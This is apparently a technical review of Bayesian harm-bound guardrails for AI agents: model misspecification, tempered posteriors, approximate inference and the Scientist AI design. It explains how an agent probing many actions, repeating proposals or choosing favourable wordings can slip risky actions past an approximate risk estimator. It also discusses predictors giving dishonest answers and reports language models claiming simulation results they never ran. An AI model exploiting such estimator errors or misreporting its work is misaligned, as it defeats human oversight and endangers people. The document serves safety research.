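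The closest model is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the correct regression curve. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence theorem for independent data can be adapted similarly, by replacing the true model with the set of closest models. But if a single model is closest, the resulting harm bound eventually covers that model's harm probability, which may be far from the real risk.

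### Two coins that alternate forever

Bengio and colleagues also give an example in which the posterior never converges. The true coin is fair, but the learner considers only two biased coins, with heads probabilities p and 1−p, and gives each a prior weight of one half.

Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two models, in which the probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4. Each heads adds 0.405 to the log-odds of the 0.6 model, and each tails subtracts the same amount. Because the two models are equally close to the truth, the log-odds have no drift, but they swing ever more widely. Each model's weight comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 40 nats, and in about 91% of runs the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the models.

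Suppose heads is the harmful outcome, so the true risk is 0.5, and let α be 0.005. In about 45% of runs, the plausible set after 10,000 tosses contains only the 0.4 coin, so the bound is too low. More data will not reduce that fraction.

The proof of the floor fails here because the true probabilities no longer cancel. Each toss multiplies the likelihood ratio of one biased coin to the other by 1.5 or 0.67, with equal probability, so the ratio grows by 8.3% per toss on average. If the coin in the denominator were the true one, the ratio could not grow on average.

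### Why the closest model may be unsafe

Relative entropy counts every kind of prediction error, and errors about rare events contribute little to the total. Suppose that harm has a true probability of 10^-4 per observation, and the learner has two models:

- The careless model gives harm a probability of 10^-9 and is right about everything else.
- The careful model is right about harm but loses 0.002 nats per observation elsewhere. A forecaster who gave a fair coin a 53.2% chance of heads would lose about as much.

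The careless model's error about harm costs it

10^-4 × ln(10^-4 ÷ 10^-9) − 10^-4 ≈ 0.00105 nats per observation

It is therefore closer to the truth, and its log-odds against the careful model rise by about 0.00095 nats per observation on average.

Each harm multiplies the careful model's odds by 100,000, so a few early harms can put it ahead. If the models start with equal weights, two harms in the first 10,000 observations would typically be enough, and the chance of at least two is about 26%. After a million observations, it would take roughly 180 harms, but only about 100 are likely. Despite having seen about 100 harms, the learner would then be practically certain of a model that puts the risk at one in a billion. The careful model would no longer be in the plausible set for any realistic α, and the true risk would be 100,000 times the bound.

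Underestimating a harm's probability h by a large factor k increases a model's expected log loss by about h × (ln k − 1) nats per observation. If the true probability is one in a million, the same hundred-thousandfold error adds about 0.00001 nats. The rarer the harm, the smaller the advantage in predicting other things that can outweigh a disastrous error about it.

Adding a model with the careful model's harm rate and the careless model's accuracy elsewhere would solve the problem, since that model would be the true one. A designer could make such combinations available by letting the part of each model that predicts harm vary independently of the rest, but the right harm rate would still have to be among the options.

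### When the posterior misses even the closest model

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple regression problem in which the posterior moves away from the closest model as data accumulate. Each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0.

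The learner's models are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, each with a constant noise level. The true noise level depends on x, so all the models are wrong, but the flat line at zero describes the average of y perfectly. With the right constant noise level, it is also the closest model to the true distribution in relative entropy. It belongs to the simplest group of models, which has substantial prior weight.

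After 100 observations, the posterior favors wiggly curves that predict badly, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the correct line. Without those points, the same method works well. In further experiments with many independent input variables, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the sample grew.

This happens because an average of bad models can be better than any single model in the class. The wiggly curves nearly agree at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere, so their average has low variance at zero and high variance away from it, much like the true distribution. No single curve with constant noise can reproduce this pattern. The posterior predictive therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the best model, although the models it averages are far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

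This is possible because the guarantee for the average survives without realizability. On any sequence of data, for any model i in the class,

total log loss of the posterior predictive ≤ total log loss of model i + ln(1/P(i))

where the log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The inequality holds because the average always includes model i with its prior weight. It limits the loss of the average but not that of the individual models, and a guardrail that takes the worst case over a plausible set depends on the individual models.

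Grünwald and van Ommen do not claim to have proved that the problem persists forever, because their experiments used finite sets of models and finite samples. In a version of the experiments with one large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed vastly more data than it would have with a correct model. In a longer 2014 report, they found that cross-validation and the standard model-selection criteria AIC and BIC also had serious problems with these data. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved inconsistency in a related but more artificial classification problem.

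### Tempering the posterior

The proposed repair is to learn more slowly by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

tempered weight of i ∝ P(i) × (likelihood of i)^η

This is Bayes' rule at η = 1, and the learner learns nothing at η = 0. A rate of about 0.4 restored good predictions in the polynomial example.

A small enough η works because it makes the closest model behave like a true one. When both models are false, the likelihood ratio of a rival to the closest model can grow on average, but the ratio raised to the power η does not if η is below some critical value. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the tempered posterior is then equivalent to an ordinary posterior over a modified class that does contain the truth. The supermartingale argument also holds again, so the closest model's posterior weight has a floor of δ times its prior weight. Learning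 is slower by a factor of about 1/η, so η = 0.4 requires about 2.5 times as much data.

The critical learning rate depends on the unknown true environment, so the SafeBayes algorithm estimates the rate from the data. For each of several rates, it goes through the observations in order and adds up the expected loss of a single model drawn at random from the tempered posterior. It then picks the rate with the lowest total. Scoring the posterior-averaged prediction instead would favor rates near 1, because hypercompression lowers that prediction's loss. In the experiments, SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and hardly worse when they were right.

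Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material lists the method's limits. The existing proof requires bounded likelihood ratios and a posterior averaged over time, and the chosen learning rate depends on the order of the data. A learning rate well below 1 is a useful warning that the model class is wrong.

Tempering does not make the closest model safe. In the example with the careless and careful models, the critical rate is about 0.08 if the models differ in many small ways outside harm. Below that rate, the learner settles on the careless model more reliably than it would without tempering, because an unlucky run of harms gives the careful model a smaller boost. For the two alternating coins, no positive rate makes the learner settle on one coin, because neither is closer to the true environment, so tempering only makes the swings between them smaller.

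Another change is to replace the log loss with the loss the user cares about, which produces a Gibbs posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of predicting a quantity with a skewed distribution. The mean is the best forecast under squared error and the median is the best under absolute error, so a learner trained for one may be wrong for the other. A learner that scored its models only on harm would rank the careful model higher, because the careless model's advantage elsewhere would no longer count. But it would get most of its evidence from harms that had already happened, and it would lose the benefit of harmless measurements, such as the ordinary rewards in the exploding bandit. Grünwald and van Ommen do not know how to build a posterior that serves several unrelated tasks at once.

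### Environments that change

A changing environment can belong to the class, since a single fixed model can describe the whole change, as with the ageing pump. But the class has to contain a model with the right kind of change, and the prior weight is spread over all the ways the change could happen.

Suppose a pump fails on 0.1% of starts for 10,000 starts, then wears out and fails on 10%. A learner with only two models, a constant 0.1% rate and a constant 10% rate, has nearly 1,000 nats of evidence for the lower rate by the time the wear begins. The higher rate then gains about 0.37 nats per start, so the two models reach even odds after about 2,700 more starts, including about 270 failures.

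If half of the prior goes to 20,000 additional models, each with a failure rate that rises from 0.1% to 10% at a different start, the model that puts the rise at the right start begins with odds of 1 to 10,000 against the constant 0.1% model. It reaches even odds after only about 25 worn-out starts, with two or three failures.

The additional models do more harm to the plausible set than to the forecast. In one of them, the change happens at the next start. This model has matched all the data so far and has the same prior weight as the true model, so any α that keeps the true model in the set keeps this one too. The bound is therefore 10% at every start, even for a new pump, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold would never let the pump run.

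More complicated changes require a tiny α. With 100 possible operating conditions and exactly three changes at unknown times in 10,000 steps, there are about 1.6 × 10^19 possible schedules. If the schedules have equal weights, the limit on the total squared error of the average forecast is only 44, but α must be below 6 × 10^-20 times δ.

A designer can avoid this by replacing the many fixed schedules with one random model, for example one in which wear begins with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each start. After a long run of successful starts, the next start has a risk of about 0.11% under that model, including a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the pump is already worn, and the guardrail allows the start. But this changes what the guarantee means. If wear really begins at random, 0.11% is the true risk given the record. If the pump has a flaw that will make it wear out at start 10,001,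 the random model is false, and the figure is an average over imagined pumps with different flaws.

### Environments that respond

When none of the models is true and the learner also chooses actions, its choices can change which model is closest to the truth. Suppose one model describes a machine well under gentle use and another does so under heavy use. The first predicts that heavy use is safe, so an agent that believes it works the machine hard. The resulting data favor the second model, which predicts danger, so the agent returns to gentle use. The new data then favor the first model again, and the agent's beliefs may cycle forever. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo studied this kind of feedback in 2016 and called the points where it can settle Berk–Nash equilibria, after Berk's theorem.

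An environment that responds to the learner's forecasts can lie outside every class the learner could use. One such environment computes the learner's forecast for the next bit and then produces whichever bit the learner considers less likely. If the class contained a correct model of this environment with a prior weight of one in a million, that model would assign each observed bit a probability of 1, while the posterior predictive would assign it at most one half. The model's weight would therefore at least double with every bit and exceed 1 after 20 bits, which is impossible. The same argument works for any positive prior weight, so the learner must give this environment zero prior weight.

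If a computer can run the learner, a slightly larger computer can run this environment. A practical version is an attacker who can read a guardrail's risk estimates and strike where they are lowest. The reflective oracles used for games between learners avoid the contradiction by answering some questions at random, but no ordinary computer can implement them exactly.

A narrower prediction task reduces the difficulty. The imitator described by Cohen and colleagues models only the demonstrator, so its environment can be anything. The difficulty returns if the demonstrator bases decisions on the imitator's forecasts.

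### Guarantees that do not need a true model

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to decision rules instead of models of the world. A designer gives each candidate rule a prior weight, then tests the rules on n independent cases from the situations in which the chosen rule will operate. In the simplest case, if a rule with prior weight w caused no harm in the test, then with probability at least 1−δ

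harm rate of the rule ≤ (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n

With w = 1 and δ = 5%, this limit is the rule of three. If w is instead one in a million and n is 10,000, the limit is 0.17%. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this result to weighted mixtures of rules and to rules with some recorded harms. Grünwald and van Ommen note that much of the theory of tempered and Gibbs posteriors comes from PAC-Bayes research.

A poor prior weakens this bound much less than it weakens the plausible-set bound. Reducing w to one in a trillion raises the limit only to about 0.31%, and the guarantee still holds. However, the guarantee does not cover any particular action. The limit is an average over the kind of situation tested, and it no longer applies if the agent's own behavior leads it into different situations.

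Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with any danger score, such as the output of an unreliable model. The designer collects n cases in which it is known whether the proposed action would cause harm, and picks the loosest threshold on the score for which

(number of harmful actions the threshold would allow + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target risk

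The probability that the guardrail allows the next action and the action causes harm is then at most the target. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the threshold may allow at most nine of the harmful actions in those cases. A score that predicts harm poorly makes the guardrail refuse more often, but the guarantee still holds.

This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Exchangeability usually fails when the agent learns or the environment drifts. The guarantee is also an average over cases and over the datasets that might have been collected, so the risk can still be high in a rare type of situation. The method also still needs data on rare harms. A target of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 cases, even if the threshold would allow no harmful action among them.

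Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, keeps the learner's hypotheses about the environment but makes them less specific. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis could be that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 on every toss and may vary in any way within that range. This set includes the fair coin that the two-coin learner lacked, as well as coins whose probability of heads depends on the learner's forecasts. The set's worst-case probability of heads is 0.6, which does not understate the true 0.5.

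The truth only has to lie inside one of the sets, which is a much weaker requirement than matching a single model exactly. But the agent must assume the worst case for everything a hypothesis leaves open. If a hypothesis allows a pump's failure rate to vary between 0.1% and 1%, the bound under that hypothesis cannot fall below 1%, however many times the pump has started successfully, because the rate could rise to 1% at the next start. If a hypothesis places no limit on the probability of harm, the bound is 100%.

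Bengio and colleagues list a related idea among their open problems. They suggest basing bounds on partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. The prior would then not need to give positive weight to a single model that is right about everything.

### Is the assumption circular?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that realizability cannot be checked independently of the guarantee it supports, because checking it would require establishing that the class contains a model of the world that is correct in every detail relevant to harm. For a system that operates in open-ended settings, the paper treats this as the original safety problem in another form.

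The usual reply is that the class must contain the true model, but nobody has to know which one it is. A person can be sure that a stranger's ten-digit phone number is on the list of all ten-digit numbers without knowing the number, and can likewise believe that some computer program describes the environment without being able to write it. In the earlier example, knowing only that A, B or C was true was enough to limit the action's risk to 40%. Claiming that the class contains the true model is therefore weaker than claiming safety, so the argument is not strictly circular.

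But the reply works best for classes too broad to be useful. The plausible-set bound also needs a lower limit on the truth's prior weight, and in a broad class, as with the 100-bit truth, that limit is so low that the guardrail blocks nearly every untried action. A designer who narrows the class to get a usable bound needs evidence that the omitted models don't matter, and the critique is that this evidence is missing. So the objection is too strong as a criticism of the theorem, but it is largely right about any class small enough to use.

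Data can at least refute the assumption. Suppose the designer claims that the truth is in the class with a prior weight of at least w. A rival forecaster, fixed in advance, can then test the claim. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality implies that

probability that the rival's total log loss ever beats the posterior predictive's by ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ) nats or more ≤ δ

For the learner with two biased coins, w is one half, so with δ at 1% the rival needs a lead of 5.3 nats. A forecaster who always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would typically have that lead after about 400 tosses. The learner's confidence in one of its coins would not indicate that both models may be wrong.

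The test requires someone to think of a better forecaster, and it detects only errors that affect the observed path. A class could pass it for years and still contain no model that correctly predicts the results of an action nobody has taken. For such actions, the independent evidence that the critique requires is still missing.

The critique also states that the bound has no approximately correct fallback if realizability fails. This is true of the theorem as Bengio and colleagues state it, but a limited fallback follows from standard inequalities. Suppose some model in the class is within ε nats of the truth per observation. Over T observations, the probabilities that the model and the truth give to any event differ by at most √(Tε/2). The model's weight therefore stays above δ times its prior weight throughout those observations with probability at least

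1 − δ − √(Tε/2)

At ε = 0.001, the extra failure probability is 10% after 20 observations and 100% after 2,000. At ε = 10^-6, it takes 20,000 observations to reach 10%. Even when the plausible set contains a nearly correct model, that model's own error about harm is an additional source of risk, and the careless model is an example of how large this error can be at a distance of 0.001 nats. The designer would need to know both ε and how wrong the nearby model could be about the proposed action to use the fallback.

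## Computing the bound with approximate posteriors

Even if the class contains the true model and the designer has a sound lower limit for its prior weight, someone still has to calculate the posterior. The exploding bandit has only 1,024 models, so a computer can update every weight after each pull. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of models, so 60 features would give about 10^18.

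The number of possible causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which, grows even faster. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 graphs, and checking a billion per second would take about 130 years. Twenty variables allow about 2 × 10^72. Computing a model's posterior probability with Bayes' rule requires all of them, because the denominator sums prior weight × likelihood over the whole class. Comparing two models is much easier because they share that denominator, so it cancels and their odds depend only on their own priors and likelihoods. Most practical methods rely on this cancellation.

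### Dangerous models that samples miss

A common approach is to draw a manageable number of models at random, each with probability equal to its posterior weight, and use their average harm probability to estimate the posterior predictive. In the example with models A, B and C, 1,000 draws estimate the posterior predictive of 0.0067 with a standard error of about 0.0013. The method works as well for a class of 10^18 models as for a class of three.

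The worst case is harder to estimate because a single model can determine it. A model with a weight of 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent draws with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Suppose this model assigns an action a 100% probability of harm and every other model assigns it a probability near zero. Missing the model lowers the average by only about 0.001 but lowers the worst case from 100% to nearly zero.

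| Posterior weight of the model | Chance that 1,000 draws miss it | Draws needed to find it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 459 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 46,000 |
| 10^-8 | 99.999% | 460 million |

Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. A guardrail can sometimes avoid constructing the set. Suppose it draws n new models each time the agent proposes an action, and uses the highest harm probability among them as the bound. The bound is valid whenever the true model is in the sample. With f as the floor under the true model's weight, δ × P(i*), the probability that the bound ever fails over T proposals is at most

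δ + T × (1 − f)^n

When f = 0.005, keeping the second term below 1% over 10,000 proposals takes about 2,760 draws per proposal, which is often feasible. When f = 10^-8, the floor for a prior weight of one in a million and a δ of 1%, it takes about 1.4 billion draws per proposal. Unlike δ, the chance of a sampling failure grows with every proposal. The calculation also assumes independent draws from the exact posterior, which practical methods rarely provide.

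### Errors in the weights

A designer can compensate for a known error in the weights by lowering α. Suppose every computed weight is within a factor of k of the correct one, and the computed weights sum to 1. The true model's computed weight is then at least δ × P(i*) ÷ k, so the plausible set still contains the true model if α is below that value. With k = 10, an α of 0.004 becomes 0.0004, and the set can contain up to 2,500 models instead of 250. If the computed weights don't sum to 1, their total could also be too high by a factor of k, so α must be divided by k². Lowering α keeps the guarantee as strong as before, but the guardrail blocks more actions.

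This doesn't work if nobody knows k. A network might give model C a weight of 10^-12 instead of 0.01, which is ten billion times too small. Anyone who thought of C could find the mistake by comparing its prior and likelihood with A's, but a designer who looks only at the network's samples would almost never see C.

A small average error doesn't limit k either. An approximation that dropped C would have a total variation distance of only 0.01 from the exact posterior. But a guardrail that used it to find the worst case for the earlier action would report a risk of 2%, when the risk under C is 40%.

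### Samplers, ensembles and trained networks

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior without computing the denominator of Bayes' rule. It starts from some model, proposes a small change, and always accepts the change if the new model has more weight. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. In the long run it visits each model in proportion to its posterior weight, but this can take a very long time. If every route from A to C passes through models with a weight of 10^-9, the sampler will typically make about a billion proposals before it leaves A in that direction. Until then its samples look stable and contain no evidence that C exists.

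A sampler can search for models that predict harm by drawing models in proportion to weight × harm probability. A, B and C would then make up 13%, 27% and 60% of the samples, although C has only 1% of the posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest lowering the sampling temperature, which favors models with the highest products even more. Cubing the products, for instance, raises C's share to 91%. However, different actions are dangerous under different models, so the guardrail has to repeat the search for each proposed action, and the search can get stuck in the same way.

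Ensembles take less computation. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Even ten independent posterior samples would miss a model with a posterior weight of 1% about 90% of the time. The networks usually aren't independent samples, because they share data, architecture and training method, and they may all make the same mistake.

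In amortized inference, a developer trains a network in advance to produce posterior samples or probabilities directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network then produces each answer quickly. Generative flow networks, one version of this method, build a model in steps, for example by adding arrows to a causal graph one at a time. They learn to reach each finished model with a probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

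Suppose those products are 90, 9 and 1 for A, B and C, and the network first chooses between A and "not A", then between B and C. It has to send 90 units of flow to A and 10 to "not A", then divide the 10 into 9 for B and 1 for C. Training adjusts the flows until the amount entering each step equals the amount leaving it, without anyone having to calculate the total of 100 beforehand. But training doesn't correct the flow to C if it never tries that route. Bengio and colleagues cite work on causal graphs as evidence that amortized inference is feasible, and suggest combining it with Monte Carlo methods.

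*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Reuter and colleagues trained transformers to produce posterior samples for several standard statistical models. The samples often matched or came close to those of slower, established methods. One test measured how well a classifier could tell the two sets of samples apart. This is a reasonable test of overall quality, but if the transformer omitted a model with a posterior weight of 0.001, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

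### Accurate averages over enormous classes

The most precise measurements come from small networks and artificial problems. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, 2025) trained transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on tasks whose posteriors can be computed exactly. In one task, the network had to learn a one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs from a few revealed pairs. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings, and training used only 100,000, so the network could not have memorized them. In another task, it had to track a hidden state that changed at random.

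On new examples, the average relative entropy between the network's forecasts and the exact ones was 0.00082 nats for unseen inputs in the mapping task and 0.00011 nats in the hidden-state task. The reported total variation distances were 0.027 and 0.018, respectively. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a relative entropy of 0.00011 nats limits the average distance to about 0.007. If 0.018 is right, the forecast probability of a single event could be off by nearly two percentage points, which is too much for a guardrail with a 1% threshold.

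These networks approximate the posterior predictive without listing the models behind it. After ten revealed pairs, about 3.6 million mappings still fit, but the correct forecast is 10% for each of the ten remaining outputs. If one of those outputs is harmful, the risk under each mapping is either 0 or 100%. The network can learn the 10% without representing any of the mappings separately, so a guardrail that uses the worst case can't get it from the forecast.

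### Testing language models for Bayesian behavior

Several researchers have suggested that language models perform Bayesian inference implicitly when they continue a list of examples in a prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with a consequence of Bayes' rule. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster has seen 50 coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.6. It invents the next toss by drawing from its own forecast, adds the result to the record, and forecasts the toss after that. Over many repetitions, the new forecasts must still average 0.6, because an invented toss contains no information about the coin. This is the martingale property that posterior weights have in Doob's proof.

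With 50 real tosses and 25 invented ones, most models passed, but GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 invented tosses, the forecasts drifted more often. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple diagnostic task written in words. Falck and colleagues describe a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The predicted outcome could depend on which patient the model fills in first.

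The experiments mostly used short sequences, because even a nearly Bayesian model can fail on long ones. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%.

Later work is more favorable in some settings. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation. The average probabilities it gave to the options drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the conversation started with a few answers that the model had given separately, and further training also reduced it. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A stable average can also be inaccurate, as it would be if a model always put a 40% risk at 0.1%.

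*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that researchers should measure them by the extra log loss they cause relative to a Bayesian forecaster. This measure suits compression and general prediction, but it penalizes errors about rare harms too lightly, as the example of the careless model showed.

Other tests measure changes in belief. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a coefficient based on the correlation between a model's updates and those that Bayes' rule prescribes. Across five families of language models that had only been pretrained, larger and more capable models tended to score higher. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure to games such as a simplified poker with a hidden card, and reports that approximately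 Bayesian updating got worse as the interaction went on. Correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were all half the right size could still get a perfect score.

The strongest results so far depend on reasoning and tools. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave language models eight fictional protein classes, a choice of six experiments, and all the probabilities needed to identify the right class. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior.

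In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly with reasoning alone. Models in this setting recognized that they needed a simulation, but sometimes reported results without running one. When Gemini could execute code, it wrote a working Monte Carlo program and performed as well as the exact Bayesian.

These results make it more plausible that a language model could do the arithmetic for a guardrail. But the prompt lists all eight hypotheses, so the model doesn't have to find a dangerous one itself. The scoring also penalizes omissions only lightly, because Filbry and colleagues raise any probability below one in a million to that level before they calculate relative entropy. A model that gave zero probability to a class with a true weight of 0.001 would lose only about 0.006 nats.

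### Agents that find the errors

The exact plausible-set bound holds for every action at once, so an agent can't defeat it by searching for an action that passes. An approximate bound loses this protection. Suppose 100 actions each have a true risk of 2%, and the logarithm of the guardrail's estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of ln 2, so estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. An action chosen at random then has about a 16% chance of passing a 1% threshold, but an agent that checks all 100 will almost certainly find one that passes. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.35%, even though that action's true risk is 2%.

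In the exploding bandit, a guardrail blocks the dangerous, high-reward arms whose risk it estimates correctly. An agent that seeks reward among the remaining arms will therefore favor dangerous ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates, even if the agent intends no harm.

Repeated proposals make this worse. If a set of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of missing the one model that predicts danger, an agent that proposes the action five times, with new samples each time, has a 90% chance of getting it approved at least once. The guardrail could store its highest estimate for each action, but the agent might then propose a slightly different action with the same effect.

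Trained networks also make systematic errors, which drawing more samples from the same network does not correct. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If the network never underestimated any action's risk by more than a factor of k, dividing the threshold by k would be enough to compensate. A low average error on randomly chosen actions does not guarantee this limit, so a developer should at least test the network on actions the agent has selected.

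### Scientist AI

In a forum post that reproduces an essay by Bengio, Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper on harm bounds, anticipates the objection that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. He agrees and says Bengio probably would too. Bengio is more optimistic about the long run, arguing in the essay that with enough computing power, trained estimators can converge to the true posterior without unlimited data, so safety could improve as computing power increases. The agent would also have more computing power to look for errors.

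Bengio and co-authors proposed a design for such an estimator, called Scientist AI, in February 2025. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero that June to develop it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In this design, a predictor estimates the probability that statements about the world are true, and separate code uses those estimates to decide what to release or block.

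In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways to answer a question. The predictor can answer directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can first propose intermediate statements that might bear on the question. The predictor then assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several sets of them. For a question about a chemical release, the Explainer might propose "the valve is corroded" and "the wind will turn toward the town". This helps only if the Explainer proposes the relevant danger. The guardrail requires only the posterior average, which is easier to approximate than a worst case.

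Bengio and colleagues define a standard of caution for the approximation. At a level of 2%, the predictor fails on a question if it gives harm a probability below 1% while the exact posterior gives more than 2%. They assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions that arise in use, and prove that such failures then become vanishingly rare as training continues. Selection is again the weak point, because an agent that searches for actions that will be approved can make rare failures common. Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins and abstention when the error may be large, but leave quantifying the error at finite computing power to future work.

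Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor which steers events through dishonest answers:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favors some predictors over others, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To illustrate, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the limit on the dangerous share after training would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C_bad is small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

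The argument is fairly persuasive about a predictor with a hidden plan of its own. It is weaker when an outside agent searches for errors, because that search can supply the coordination. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries outside the paper's scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

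### From a sentence to an event

A guardrail also has to turn a rule such as "do not harm the river" into an event with a probability. Bengio and colleagues consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand. They propose learning to interpret sentences as formal variables, with a probability for each possible interpretation.

Suppose one reading of the rule, with a weight of 0.9, prohibits killing fish, and another, with a weight of 0.1, prohibits any lasting change to the river. A proposed discharge has a 0.1% chance of killing fish and a 20% chance of causing a lasting change. The average risk of breaking the rule is about 2%, and the worst case over the two readings is 20%. Measurements of the river can improve the estimates of 0.1% and 20%, but only evidence about what the author of the rule meant can change the weights.

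Scientist AI treats every statement as a true-or-false variable and distinguishes facts from claims. "The operator reported no leak" may be a certain fact even if "there was no leak" is false. Whenever the data record a claim, the Explainer has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because a single fact, such as a leak, can explain an operator's report, a sensor reading and dead fish. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

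Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a network to report what it has learned about the world, instead of what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves this problem, since the network may have internal representations that it can't express in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a full solution is unnecessary, because people could trust the system's confident answers even if it fails to report some of what it has learned. That would be enough for a guardrail that blocked an action whenever the predictor was unsure.

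Wording can also change the estimate. Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models gave the same probability to different descriptions of one event and consistent probabilities to related events. When they asked about the events in separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and consistency rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that writes its own proposals could therefore choose the description with the lowest estimated risk. A guardrail can reduce this problem by querying the model with several descriptions of the same harm and using the highest estimate.

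Some disagreements about harm are about values. Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only for statements with a definite truth value, and say that Scientist AI has no guarantee of converging to the moral truth. The predictor can be asked whether more than 50 kilograms of gas will escape, but perhaps not whether the leak is acceptable. Someone has to choose the concrete events that count as harm, and if they leave out something important, the computed risk will omit it even if the posterior is exact.
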